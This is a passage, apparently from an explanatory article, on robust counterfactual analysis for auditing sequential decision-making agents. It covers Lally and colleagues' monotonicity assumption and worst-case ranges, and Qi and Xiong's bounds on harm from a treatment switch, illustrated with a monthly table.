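Lally and colleagues consider the 65% implausible. State 2 was possible in the observed step but didn't occur, so they see no reason for its probability to rise above the usual 60%. They rule out such increases with an assumption they call counterfactual monotonicity, which is different from assuming that an action never harms anyone. State 0 was also possible but didn't occur, so neither probability can rise. Since the two add up to 100%, they must be exactly 40% for state 0 and 60% for state 2. The assumption is intuitive, but the transition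 probabilities can't confirm it, and Lally and colleagues let users remove it.

In larger problems, this assumption and a related one about when an outcome can change usually made little difference. In a simulation of sepsis treatment, the ranges averaged 14 percentage points wide with or without them. The assumptions made more difference in a navigation task where the agent's moves often went wrong, reducing the average width from 65 points to 55.

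The same navigation task shows why correct averages are weak evidence for a causal model. Lally and colleagues used records of one policy to estimate the average reward of a better one. The Gumbel-max model's estimate was close to the true value, and their own range contained it. But averaging over many records largely removes the effect of the pairing, so a model can pass this test and still be wrong about what would have happened in a particular case.

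They also looked for changes to the agent's actions that would have worked well under the least favourable compatible model. In the difficult navigation task, these changes had an average worst-case reward of −81, compared with −230 for changes chosen using the Gumbel-max model. Part of this advantage is expected because the method selects changes for their worst-case reward, but the gap still shows how much worst-case reward an auditor can lose by relying on one model.

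### Whether the uncertainty grows or shrinks

Lally and colleagues warn that wide ranges compound over many steps. Suppose an auditor knows only that, at each step, a safer action would have prevented an accident with a probability between 80% and 100%. If ten such steps all had to go well, the probability that the safer actions would have prevented an accident is between 11% and 100%.

*Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) uses ranges that also allow for errors in the estimated transition probabilities. Its method searches for the fewest changes to an agent's actions that would have led to a good enough expected result under every process and causal model consistent with the data. An auditor who relies on a single estimated process might blame a patient's death on one wrong dose, even though other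 processes that fit the data equally well imply that the patient would have died anyway.

The uncertainty can also shrink over time if the agent makes only one questionable choice and then acts the same way whatever happened. Suppose two treatments each leave 25% of patients ill after a month, so switching from one to the other harms between 0 and 25% of patients. All patients then receive the same care. Each month, 10% of those who were well the month before are ill, as are 30% of those who were ill. A formula from Qi and Xiong gives the following ranges for the share of patients who would be ill because of the switch.

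| Month | Ill on either treatment | Harm, from that month's rates alone | Harm, using every month's rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 0–25% | 0–25% |
| 2 | 15% | 0–15% | 0–10% |
| 3 | 13% | 0–13% | 0–4% |
| 4 | 12.6% | 0–12.6% | 0–1.6% |

The range narrows because once a patient would be in the same state under both treatments, the two states will match from then on. If the two states differ, the chance that they will still differ a month later is at most 10% + 30%, or 40%, so the maximum harm falls by 60% each month.

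This calculation assumes that only the patient's current state matters and that each month's chance factors are independent of earlier ones. A lasting trait such as an allergy would violate the second assumption. Qi and Xiong looked for such dependence in EpiCare, a public simulator of medical treatment, and found almost none, even when simulated patients had persistent traits, but real patients may be different.

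The result also depends on detailed records. In another of Qi and Xiong's examples, the maximum harm is 32% when the auditor knows how patients move through the intermediate states, but 50% when the auditor knows only how often each initial state leads to a bad outcome. An auditor should therefore require an agent's operators to record these intermediate states. If the agent keeps making different choices, the uncertainty may not fade, because each choice can create new differences between what happened and what would have happened.
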